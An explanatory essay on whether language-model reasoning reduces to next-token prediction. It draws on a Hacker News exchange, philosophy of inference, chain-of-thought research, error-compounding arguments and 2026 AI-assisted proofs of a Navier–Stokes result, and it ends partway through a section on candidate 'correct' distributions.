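# Can reasoning be reduced to choosing the next token, and what does chain-of-thought training add?

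## The claim and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and they now write software and prove theorems, producing one small piece of text at a time. People have argued for years over whether "predicting the next word" describes this fairly, usually with the suggestion that a machine that only does that cannot be reasoning. According to one argument, the models do only pick the next word, but thinking, at least where it is deduction, comes down to the same thing.

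### How a language model writes

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Suppose the text so far is "All ravens are birds. All birds lay eggs. So all ravens". One run of the network over this text, called a forward pass, produces a next-token distribution, which gives a probability to every token in the model's vocabulary. For example, it might give about 80% to "lay", 15% to "are", 5% to "have" and almost nothing to the many thousands of others.

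A much simpler piece of software then picks a token. It can sample, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "lay" comes out four times in five. Or it can always take the most probable token, which is greedy decoding. A setting called temperature, written *T*, covers the ground between. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they again add up to 1:

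$$p_T(x)=\frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y p(y)^{1/T}}$$

At *T* = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. At *T* = 0.5 the probability of "lay" rises from 80% to 96%. At *T* = 2 it falls to 59%, and the probability of "are" rises to 26%. As *T* approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

The software appends the drawn token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. After "lay", "eggs" will have nearly all the probability. The loop repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of its answer. Such a model is called autoregressive, meaning that each token depends on all the earlier ones, including those the model produced itself. The basic loop never deletes a token, so if the model had drawn "are" instead of "lay", the sentence would have had to continue from "are".

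### How developers train one

The probabilities come from training, which starts with pre-training, the longest-established stage. Developers take a very large body of existing text and adjust the network to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The usual score is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the raven text really continued with "lay", the loss is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22; if it continued with "have", the loss is about 3.0. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) defines pre-training as minimising the expected log loss over a corpus. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

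Developers then train the base model further. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests with suitable responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raises the probability of the kinds of answer that people prefer. Below, "reward training" means reinforcement learning in which the model's own answers are checked and those that pass are made more probable. When the check is automatic, as it can be for a sum or a computer program, researchers call it reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

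Reward training matters here because it changes the text a model writes before its answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a model can give a number straight away, or it can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add them to get 408. This intermediate text, which the model reads back as input, is called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, usually through reward training, to write a long chain of thought. Willison (2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, as saying that models under reward training learn by themselves to break a problem into intermediate calculations and go back and forth over it. He also quotes Karpathy as saying that this stage used computing power that companies had originally meant for pre-training. According to *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025), essentially every major developer had released a reasoning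 model by the end of 2025, though pre-training remained the foundation.

None of this changes the loop. In August 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher pointed out that in GPT-OSS, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's text) controls how much the model reasons. The network emits its reasoning as ordinary tokens, without a separate reasoning mechanism, and has been trained to emit more or fewer of them depending on that line.

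### The claim

In early March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth published a note, *Claude's Cycles*, about an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Claude Opus 4.6, a reasoning model Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, had solved it. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Knuth called the result a dramatic advance in "automatic deduction and creative problem solving".

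On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a reader of the note asked how this could be if language models just find the most probable next word. A user called dilap replied that this description is fair only for base models, since later training teaches other behaviours, such as solving problems. Dilap thought it too dismissive even for base models, because a network that learned to predict the writing of mathematicians at work would have to get good at thinking like a mathematician.

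Another user, gpm, disagreed with the first part, arguing that later training leaves the model still predicting next-token probabilities and "just changes the probability distribution that it is approximating". gpm then made a larger claim, that to the extent that thinking is a series of deductions from prior facts, it reduces to "pick the next most probable token from the correct probability distribution".

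Murray Shanahan described this idea earlier in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He listed among the field's surprises that, with a good enough model, much of what takes intelligence in a person "can be reduced to next token prediction". Shanahan gave this reduction as a reason for caution about words like "knows" and "believes", while gpm takes it as a reason to think that next-token prediction may be enough.

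The Hacker News comment is only a few sentences long and leaves most of its steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. The thinking in question is a series of deductions.
2. A string of tokens can express those deductions.
3. It is possible to sample any distribution over sequences one token at a time.
4. For the task at hand, some distribution is the correct one.
5. A model can compute the next-token probabilities of that distribution.
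6. Training can find a model that does so.

gpm explicitly states the opening premise as a condition, and it leaves out a good deal. Knuth's phrase included creative problem solving as well as deduction, and finding the right thing to try is not obviously deduction.

Premise 3 is the safest because it follows from the chain rule of probability. It is also the least informative. The chain rule holds for every sequence, including the keystrokes of a person typing a letter, so it cannot distinguish text that comes from reasoning from text that does not. The whole difficulty is in defining "correct". In the raven example, the correct distribution could be the one that matches what people tend to write after two such sentences, or the one that puts all its probability on conclusions that follow. The two differ wherever people commonly make a mistake, and a model that matched the first perfectly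 would reproduce the mistake at the human rate.

The first four premises would be enough for a claim about thinking in general. The last two are about actual machines, and either could be false even if every premise before it were true. There might be no network of practical size that can compute the right probabilities, or one might exist that no known training method can produce.

The phrase "pick the next most probable token" is also imprecise. It literally describes greedy decoding, but gpm says elsewhere in the same comment that sampling can roughly be described this way. The two can give different results over a long text, since the most likely token now may lead only to unlikely continuations. The comment's argument does not seem to depend on which one is meant, and premise 3 is stated in terms of sampling.

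In reply, dilap dropped the question of what later training adds and objected to the word "predict". dilap wrote that the network takes in tokens and gives out probabilities, that nothing about this is inherently predictive, and that the word is left over from how the models were first trained. Others turned to Turing completeness, the ability in principle to run any program, which gpm thought was beside the point. By now the two nearly agreed about how the network works, but still disagreed about whether to call it prediction.

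### Three meanings of "next-token predictor"

"Choosing the next token" can describe how a model produces its output, what pre-training rewards, or what the network computes internally. Much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

Every autoregressive model, at every stage of training, produces its output by choosing the next token. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts this description but disputes the inference that the pre-training objective limits what the finished system can do. The paper's example is GeneGPT, which connected Codex, an OpenAI model, to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions where language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model still produced one token at a time, but some of the tokens formed database queries, and it received the results as text. This is fair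 evidence against the inference, but it is little evidence of what the network could work out without tools.

The phrase describes what pre-training rewards. It also fits instruction tuning, which normally applies the same log loss to the example responses, but it stops fitting when reinforcement learning begins. Even where the phrase fits, it needs care, because predicting during training differs from writing afterwards, a distinction that *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) emphasizes. During pre-training, the network receives the real text up to each point, regardless of what it would have written itself (this is called teacher forcing). When it writes, it has to continue its own output, including any mistakes.

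Skill at writing can differ widely from skill at predicting the next token. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that even after an hour or two of practice, people guessed the next token of web text less accurately than GPT-2-small, a very small model by today's standards. Yet people write more coherently than GPT-2. The paper's explanation is that a predictor must account for every plausible continuation, while a writer needs only one good one.

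In reward training, the model no longer has a text to match. Garrin McGoldrick illustrates the difference with two chess systems, in a comparison summarised by Downes (2026). One learns from grandmasters' games and predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play in a given position. The other learns partly from games it generated by its own exploration, and it chooses the move with the best chance of winning. Both output a next move, but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second a next-move predictor.

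*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the added quality "steering". Its example is a dirty joke whose most likely last word is an obscenity. A model trained not to swear will often end the joke differently, even if the network could still predict the usual ending.

gpm's remark that later training "just changes" the distribution being approximated can be defended, but "just" understates the change. In pre-training, the model approximates the distribution of the text. In reward training, its answers pass or fail a check. The model can still be described as approximating a distribution, such as one concentrated on answers that pass, but the target is then a standard of success and no longer a record of what people wrote.

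What goes on inside the network is a separate question. *Predictive Minds* (2023) notes that some researchers distinguish the trained model from the process that trained it, and hold that the model need not share that process's objective. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, an article in The New Atlantis, describes an early case. Alec Radford trained a model only to predict the next character of product reviews, and it came to track whether a review was happy or angry because that helped with the prediction.

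Explaining behaviour also requires this level. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski (2024) replied to Shanahan by imagining two systems, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, but that alone does not explain why the first is good on questions about no-hitters and bad on questions about whisking eggs.

### Piper, the commenters and Alexander

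The Hacker News exchange briefly repeated an argument that had run through two widely read newsletters in the weeks before. Kelsey Piper began it with *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument in 2026. She criticized an article in The Atlantic by Tyler Austin Harper, who had written that the models produce text "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word follows another. Piper answered that this describes only one stage of their training.

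To show the difference, Piper ran the base version of GPT-2 on her laptop. Given "who was the president in 1880", it continued the sentence with invented political history. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, it treated the instruction as more text to continue and produced a story about a Mrs. Taylor and her documents. A current chatbot tries to answer in verse. It will also write deliberately unpredictable text on request. Piper took this as a sign that prediction has become an ability the model can use, even to avoid predictable text, and no longer describes what the model is.

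Piper's vivid demonstration does not separate the effect of later training from the effects of size and data, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny, as she admits. It therefore cannot support her stronger claim that almost all of the intelligent behaviour comes from the work done after pre-training.

A reader commented beneath the article that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage. The reader argued that fine-tuning shifts the distribution and the hidden part of the prompt shifts it further, but that almost all the information was already in the base model. This is gpm's point about later training, used here to defend Harper. The account of the shifting distribution is right as a description of output, and Piper's examples don't refute it. The claim that the base model already held almost all the information is empirical and the opposite of Piper's, and neither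 the reader nor Piper offered a measurement.

Scott Alexander responded to the commenters' objection in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 26 February 2026). He argued that the critics confuse levels, and he compared the levels in humans and machines. He did not try to show that later training makes the difference.

Evolution optimised humans for survival and reproduction. The genome could not hold everything they needed, so they also evolved ways of learning. According to the theory of predictive coding, the most powerful of these is to keep predicting the next piece of sensory input and to adjust the brain when the prediction fails. A child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But an adult doing a sum is doing arithmetic, not thinking about reproduction or the next sensation.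 For an AI, companies play the role of evolution, and next-token prediction plays the role of predictive coding. What the network does when given a sum is likewise a separate question. Alexander concluded that humans are also next-token predictors, near enough, on the levels where an AI is one.

His concrete evidence was an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally a next-token task. The network represents its position in the line along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares that position with the expected line length by, in effect, rotating the curves.

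Predictive coding is a theory of the brain, and Alexander calls the parallel close but inexact. He also concedes that the comparison with evolution, taken alone, mixes up two of his levels. Neither weakness undermines the central point, which needs only one clear case of an optimising process whose products do not have its goal in mind, and evolution is such a case. So the fact that a model was trained to predict tokens does not imply that it is merely guessing tokens inside.

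The opposite inference does not follow either. Alexander writes that the inside of an AI's thoughts "probably looks like a world-model", and the line-break study gives limited support for this. It shows an orderly mechanism where a critic might have expected a table of word frequencies, but that mechanism counts characters, which is far short of deduction.

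## Deduction as a series of steps

In a deduction, the conclusion has to be true if the premises are. Logicians write a deduction as a list of lines, each either a premise or a line that follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Such a list is a string of tokens, and mathematicians now write some of their proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. So the second premise of gpm's argument, that a string of tokens can express the deductions, is in little doubt for mathematics. The first premise, that the thinking in question is a series of deductions, is more doubtful, because a finished proof leaves out most of the work of finding it.

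### Valid steps and useful steps

Take three premises:

1. It rained last night.
2. If it rained last night, the streets are wet.
3. If the streets are wet, the race is off.

Proving that the race is off takes two more lines. The first, "The streets are wet", follows from lines 1 and 2. The second, "The race is off", follows from that new line and line 3. Both steps use modus ponens, the rule that "Q" follows from "P" and "if P then Q".

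The rules of logic allow many other fourth lines. One rule joins any two earlier lines with "and", even a line with itself: "It rained last night and it rained last night." Another joins an earlier line to any statement at all with "or": "It rained last night or Paris is in Spain." The rules also apply to each new line, so a writer could keep adding valid lines forever without reaching the conclusion.

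If ruling out the silly moves leaves 20 sensible ones at each point, there are still about ten trillion ways to write the next ten lines, and perhaps only a handful of them prove the theorem. Checking any one of them takes only ten small steps, so most of the difficulty is in the search, and the rules of deduction don't show which move to choose. Thoughts like "try induction" and "this looks like a dead end" are useful in the search, but neither is a deduction. A language model that writes proofs has to give high probability to the valid lines that lead toward a proof, which is much harder than avoiding invalid ones.

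The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) separated logic from reasoning more sharply. Modus ponens has no exceptions as a principle of logic, but there are exceptions to the corresponding rule about belief, that anyone who believes "P" and "if P then Q" should come to believe "Q". For example, someone who believes lines 1 and 2 may look out of the window and see dry streets. Their beliefs can't all be true, but logic doesn't determine which one to give up, and it may be sensible to give up line 1. Harman also argued that a mind that drew every valid conclusion would be cluttered with trivia.

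Logic still governs some reasoning directly, as when a mathematician assumes a statement in order to refute it, without ever believing it. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so logic seems a hopeless guide for anyone with inconsistent beliefs. Paraconsistent logics reject that rule, and Koji Tanaka argues that anyone who accepts such a logic should reject Harman's position too. But these logics still don't determine which premise to drop when a contradiction arises.

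gpm's comment speaks of deductions from prior facts, and if the facts are fixed, the problem does not arise. A language model, however, also builds on its own earlier mistakes, so it needs some way of taking a line back.

### What applies the rule

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue from 1895, shows that no list of lines is enough by itself. Achilles has two premises from Euclid, A and B, and the conclusion Z:

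- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z follows from them. Achilles asks it to grant one more line, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and has him write it down, then points out that someone could accept A, B and C and still doubt that Z follows. So Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He adds E in the same way, and when the narrator returns much later, the notebook holds about a thousand such steps. The Tortoise has accepted all of them but still has not accepted Z.

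Achilles keeps adding the rule as another premise, but premises don't produce a conclusion until something applies a rule to them, and another line in the notebook can't do that. In Lean, a program applies the rules. In a language model, the text so far corresponds to the notebook, and only the forward pass could apply the rules. An instruction to "use modus ponens" is like the Tortoise's line C. It may make a good step more likely, but only if the network can already apply the rule.

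The account of human inference in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Inferential Transitions* (2017) fits this picture quite well. They describe the core of inference as a move from one language-like representation to another, guided by a rule built into the architecture of the mind. The thinker does not have to consult a statement of the rule. In a language model, training would have to put the rule into the network's weights, and it may put in a wrong rule instead, such as a common fallacy. A network may also give the valid continuation a probability of only 99%, whereas the proof assistant Lean applies its rules every time.

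Given Carroll's point, gpm's reduction of reasoning to "pick the next token from the correct distribution" describes where a deduction appears in the text but doesn't explain how a system performs it. Drawing a token from a distribution is trivial, so any deduction has to happen while the network computes the distribution.

Paul Boghossian thinks that inference takes more than a reliable move from premises to conclusion. His *What is inference?* (2012) describes a depressive whose thought "I am having so much fun" regularly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The depressive has not inferred the second thought from the first. According to Boghossian, a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason, a requirement he calls the Taking Condition. This condition also explains why nobody could infer Fermat's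 Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The step would never lead from truth to falsehood, but without the long proof, an ordinary person cannot see that the axioms support the theorem.

A language model could easily write that step. The theorem appears many times in its training data, so the model might give it a high probability after the axioms and a "therefore". It would then have recalled a true conclusion without deducing it. So a correct conclusion in the right place is weak evidence of deduction, whether or not one accepts the Taking Condition.

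Several philosophers reject the taking condition. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, object that children and animals seem to reason without having a concept of support. They also question how the "taking" works. If it is an extra premise, Carroll's regress starts again, and if the thinker has to infer that the premises support the conclusion, that inference needs its own taking. They find it more plausible that a reasoner *treats* the premises as support, which does not require representing them that way. Crispin Wright (2012) would also drop the condition, and Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, argues that people regularly infer without representing what they are responding to or why. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, rejects it too, but thinks any theory has to explain why nobody can rationally draw an inference while judging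 it to be bad.

The objections to Boghossian's condition as a requirement on all inference seem strong. If he is nevertheless right, a machine might write flawless proofs without inferring anything, because by inference he means a conscious act by a person. gpm's claim about *thinking* would then fail, but a claim about which problems such a machine can solve would be unaffected. On the weaker view, inference depends on whether the premises help produce the conclusion in the right way, which experiments can test.

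### Why intermediate steps help

Writing out steps can improve a model's answer even though it adds no new facts about the world. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) traces the benefit to the fact that most texts in the training data deal with a few closely related things. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few texts mention France and the climate of Paris together. A model asked about the climate of France's capital will probably do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

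To get from A to C by way of B, the model in effect uses this formula:

$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A)$$

Suppose a cloudy evening (A) brings rain (B) 60% of the time, and the streets are wet the next morning (C) 90% of the time after rain and 10% otherwise. After a cloudy evening, the chance of wet streets is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%. Someone who had never recorded clouds and wet streets together could still work this out. The formula assumes that A and C are independent given B, meaning that clouds affect the streets only through rain. If the city washed its streets only after clear evenings, the answer would be wrong.

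Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of the claim for a chain of variables where the training data contains only neighbouring pairs. Their idealised learner minimises its prediction loss plus a term that favours uniform guesses. It learns a blend of the true probabilities and a uniform guess for neighbours, but only the uniform guess for distant pairs, which never appear together in the data. Predicting a distant variable through the intermediate ones gives a blend with some weight λ on the true probabilities, so the squared bias is (1 − λ)² times that of the direct answer.

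They then trained small networks from scratch on artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables. In each world, 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together in the training data. When each training sample covered a small neighbourhood of connected variables, a network estimated these unseen relations much better if it first generated values for some variables in between. The network could choose those variables itself, but generating irrelevant ones did not help. When the samples showed almost all the variables at once, intermediate steps did not help substantially. A network trained on such samples, with no pairs kept apart, needed over three times as much training to reach the same accuracy by direct prediction. When the variables that appeared together had little influence on one another, the networks had no reliable steps to chain.

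The experiment is good evidence that steps let a predictor combine things it has never seen combined. Deduction is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. But the experiment barely tests search, because one or two intermediate variables were generally enough, according to the slides by Prystawski and colleagues. Proofs can need thousands of steps, and an error can occur at any of them.

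### Whether errors compound

Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this into an argument against autoregressive models in general. LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, defines *e* as the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 500-token answer about 0.7% of the time. LeCun called this problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and according to PPC Land he was still describing such models as doomed in September 2025.

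The algebra is right, but it assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*). Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

The assumption that errors are independent matters least. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one, so errors cluster. The higher rate after a mistake does not lower the chance of completing a chain with no errors, because that chance depends only on the error rate while every step so far is correct.

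The constant rate is a bigger simplification. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that a few key tokens carry most of the risk:

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Here *k* is the number of key tokens, and the two error rates are those for key tokens and for all others. Uneven risk alone changes little. If 10 of 500 tokens are key, with a 5% error rate on those and 0.01% on the rest, the chance of success is about 57%, almost the same as if the risk were spread evenly. Uneven risk helps if key tokens become rarer as the text grows. A text of 5,000 tokens with only 20 key ones has a 22% chance of success, compared with 0.4% if every token carried the average risk from the shorter text.

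Measurements on long tasks show that the error rate can rise or fall. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of words and numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models made almost no errors on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, the models made more new errors, and this happened in larger models too. It did not happen in Qwen3 models in reasoning mode, which were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a clean one.

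*DEDUCE* tested models on school mathematics problems altered to rule out memorised answers, and found that they reasoned less consistently as the number of steps grew. Errors carried over from earlier steps were not the main cause, so the later steps seem to have been harder in themselves.

Other data suggest instead that AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) become less likely to fail as a task goes on. METR, a research organisation, measures a task's length by how long a person needs for it, and rates agents by the length of task they complete half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that agents fail at a constant rate during a task, much as LeCun's formula implies. He withdrew the suggestion in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton found falling rates for every model. At a constant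 rate, an agent would have about a 0.1% chance of completing a task ten times as long as those it completes half the time. Hamilton's estimates put the chance at about 6% for agents and about 20% for people. Part of the fall may reflect differences between tasks, since an agent that is still going after several hours is probably on a task that suits it.

The level of *e* matters even more than its shape. By LeCun's formula, the chance of success drops to half after 69 steps if the error rate is 1%, and after 693 steps if it is 0.1%. Sinha and colleagues also tested how many numbers a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that answered directly could add no more than six. GPT-5, using a chain of thought, reached 2,176, which at a constant error rate would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. Addition is easier than a proof because the order of the steps does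 not matter. Still, the formula sets no lower limit on *e*. By early 2026 METR's task lengths were growing about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

That leaves recovery, the assumption on which LeCun's conclusion really depends. Once a token has left the set of correct answers, no later token can bring the text back, but this is true only if "correct" means free of any mistake. A chain of thought that reads "17 × 4 is 78. No, it is 68" can still end in the right answer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) puts this formally. A plain chain is correct only if every step is. Where the writer can backtrack, what counts is the derivation that remains after removing the steps it has retracted. This is Harman's dropped premise again, and it has a large effect on the arithmetic. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, and some probability *r* per step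 of getting back. In the long run the share of time on track is then

$$\frac{r}{e+r}$$

With *e* at 1% and *r* at 10%, that is 91%, however long the text. With *r* at zero, it is LeCun's result.

Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test, and the evidence suggests that models often fail to recover from errors. *SecondChance* (2026) looked at errors by AI agents for which a working repair was known to exist. On two of its test sets, the best of twelve models completed 54% of the repairs when it had a plan to follow. Without a plan, nine of the twelve repaired nothing. Among 30 runs analysed in detail, nine errors became irreparable as soon as the agent acted, while 14 were still fixable at the end.

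Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the mistake. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often such teams correct themselves, but it does show that having the evidence in context doesn't guarantee that agents will correct an error.

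Restarting from a point before the error looks more promising. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) restarted failed solutions from the last sound passage, and at least one new continuation reached the right answer in a substantial share of cases. Something outside the basic loop has to choose the restart point and recognise a good result.

An outside system can also catch errors as they occur. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system gave every move to a fresh model call that saw only what it needed for that move, and drew answers until one led the others by *k* votes. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and has one wrong rival, the vote picks the right one with probability

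$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At *p* = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of four gives 99%. With only one answer per move, there would be practically no chance of a perfect run. The system completed the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models that were not reasoning models. *LEAD* (2026) likewise concludes that long tasks need to be broken into parts, because errors still compound in larger models, even though they make fewer per step.

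The vote works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one, and the researchers had defined the steps in advance, so the system did not have to search for them. Even so, the result answers LeCun on the narrow point, because the model was an ordinary autoregressive one and any redesign was in the software around it.

### How two proofs of 2026 came about

Much harder cases have since come from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that settled one of the Millennium Prize problems. It shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can produce speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, from a smooth start and under a smooth outside force. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof.

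The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their groups. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. It also set them easier problems. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had solved one of these, a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. This result led OpenAI's researchers to move agents over from other Millennium problems, give them the Euler solution and encourage different groups to try different approaches. Later the researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

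The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and had a proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The work on this problem used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. A single chain of that length, with no errors corrected along the way, would need an error rate of about one in 190 billion tokens to have an even chance of being flawless.

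Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced related results 12 hours earlier, including a breakdown in the Euler equations with an outside force. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they worked with several AI models and made slow progress for most of a year. By 22 August they had a proof that passed Lean's check. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". They published their Lean files, according to The Next Web, so anyone can run the check.

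Both teams built on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. The remaining step was to do this while keeping the outside force smooth. The AI systems therefore did not have to find the whole approach themselves, but the people who knew the method best had been unable to complete that step.

According to OpenAI, the agents found their proof before it was formally checked in Lean. The check is an excellent reason to believe the result, provided people confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but it does not explain how the agents corrected their errors while searching for the proof. Running code and reading one another's work may have helped.

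Each agent wrote one token at a time, but neither proof came from a single chain. Software, other models and OpenAI's staff determined what went into each agent's input, which problems received more agents and which ideas reached other agents. The final Lean proof is a series of deductions in exactly gpm's sense, but the work that found it included rival guesses, borrowed ideas and changes of direction. OpenAI has not reported how far a single agent would get with the same 130 billion tokens, so it is unclear whether the problem required many agents or whether using many only made the work faster.

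## What the correct distribution would be

gpm's claim about reasoning ends with the words "the correct probability distribution", and two of the six premises behind it concern that phrase. Premise 3, that it is possible to sample any distribution over sequences one token at a time, is a theorem with a short proof. Premise 4, that some distribution is the correct one for the task at hand, needs a definition of "correct", and there are several that disagree.

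### From whole texts to next tokens

Imagine a language with only four possible texts. Three start with the token *a* but end differently, and each has a probability of 0.2. The fourth starts with *b* and has a probability of 0.4.

The texts that start with *a* have a total probability of 0.6, so the first token is *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4. After *a*, each of the three endings has a probability of 0.2/0.6, or one third, and after *b*, the only ending has a probability of 1. Multiplying the probability of the first token by the probability of the ending gives the probability of the whole text, for example 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2.

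The same procedure works for any distribution over finite texts. Write *P*(*y*₁…*yₜ*) for the total probability of all texts that begin with the tokens *y*₁ to *yₜ*. The next-token probability is then a ratio:

$$\pi(y_t\mid y_1\ldots y_{t-1})=\frac{P(y_1\ldots y_t)}{P(y_1\ldots y_{t-1})}$$

Multiply these ratios along a text of *n* tokens, where the last token marks the end:

$$\frac{P(y_1)}{1}\times\frac{P(y_1y_2)}{P(y_1)}\times\cdots\times\frac{P(y_1\ldots y_n)}{P(y_1\ldots y_{n-1})}=P(y_1\ldots y_n)$$

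Multiplying these ratios cancels each numerator with the next denominator, leaving only the probability of the whole text. Drawing one token after another from them therefore produces each text with exactly the probability it has in the original distribution.

Only these next-token probabilities produce every text with the right probability. Any second set that did so would also have to write each opening with a chance equal to *P* of that opening. Dividing the chance of the first *t* tokens by the chance of the first *t* − 1 gives the ratio above, so the two sets agree after every opening that can occur. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) uses the same telescoping product to show that sequence distributions and next-token distributions correspond one to one. The paper caps the length of a text because, without a cap, next-token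 probabilities could allow a text that never ends.

That settles premise 3, but the proof gives no cheap way to work out *P*, which is a sum over every possible continuation.

### Three candidates

The most obvious candidate is the distribution of what people write, which is what pre-training aims at. Blondel and colleagues prove that scoring one token at a time is enough to recover this distribution in principle. If the model could be any function, it would reach the lowest possible log loss by matching the distribution over whole texts exactly. But that distribution would include human mistakes, and it is hard to define for new questions. Nobody had written down a solution to Knuth's open problem, so there was no human frequency to match. The target would have to be what people would write rather than what they did write, and the existing record is compatible with many versions of that.

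*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example that makes the candidate distributions easy to compare. A model has to answer "what is 2 + 2?". It starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing 60%. It answers 4 in 95% of cases after planning, when it calculates, but in only 55% after guessing. In all other cases it answers 5. Overall it is right 71% of the time, with 38% coming from planning and 33% from guessing.

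The next candidate keeps only the correct solutions. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, start from a base model and a checker *v* that gives 1 to a correct text and 0 to any other:

$$p_c(y\mid x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,v(y,x)$$

Here *x* is the question and *y* a complete answer. The wrong answers disappear and the correct ones keep their relative probabilities. Many other distributions are also always right, such as one that gives the same planned solution every time. This one is the closest to the base model, where the measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

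$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

To see why, let *Z* be the base model's chance of being right. For any distribution *q* that is always right, the divergence from the base model is KL(*q*‖*p_c*) − ln *Z*, which is smallest when *q* equals *p_c*. In the toy example, the divergence is −ln 0.71, or 0.34, for filtering and −ln 0.38, or 0.97, for always giving the planned solution.

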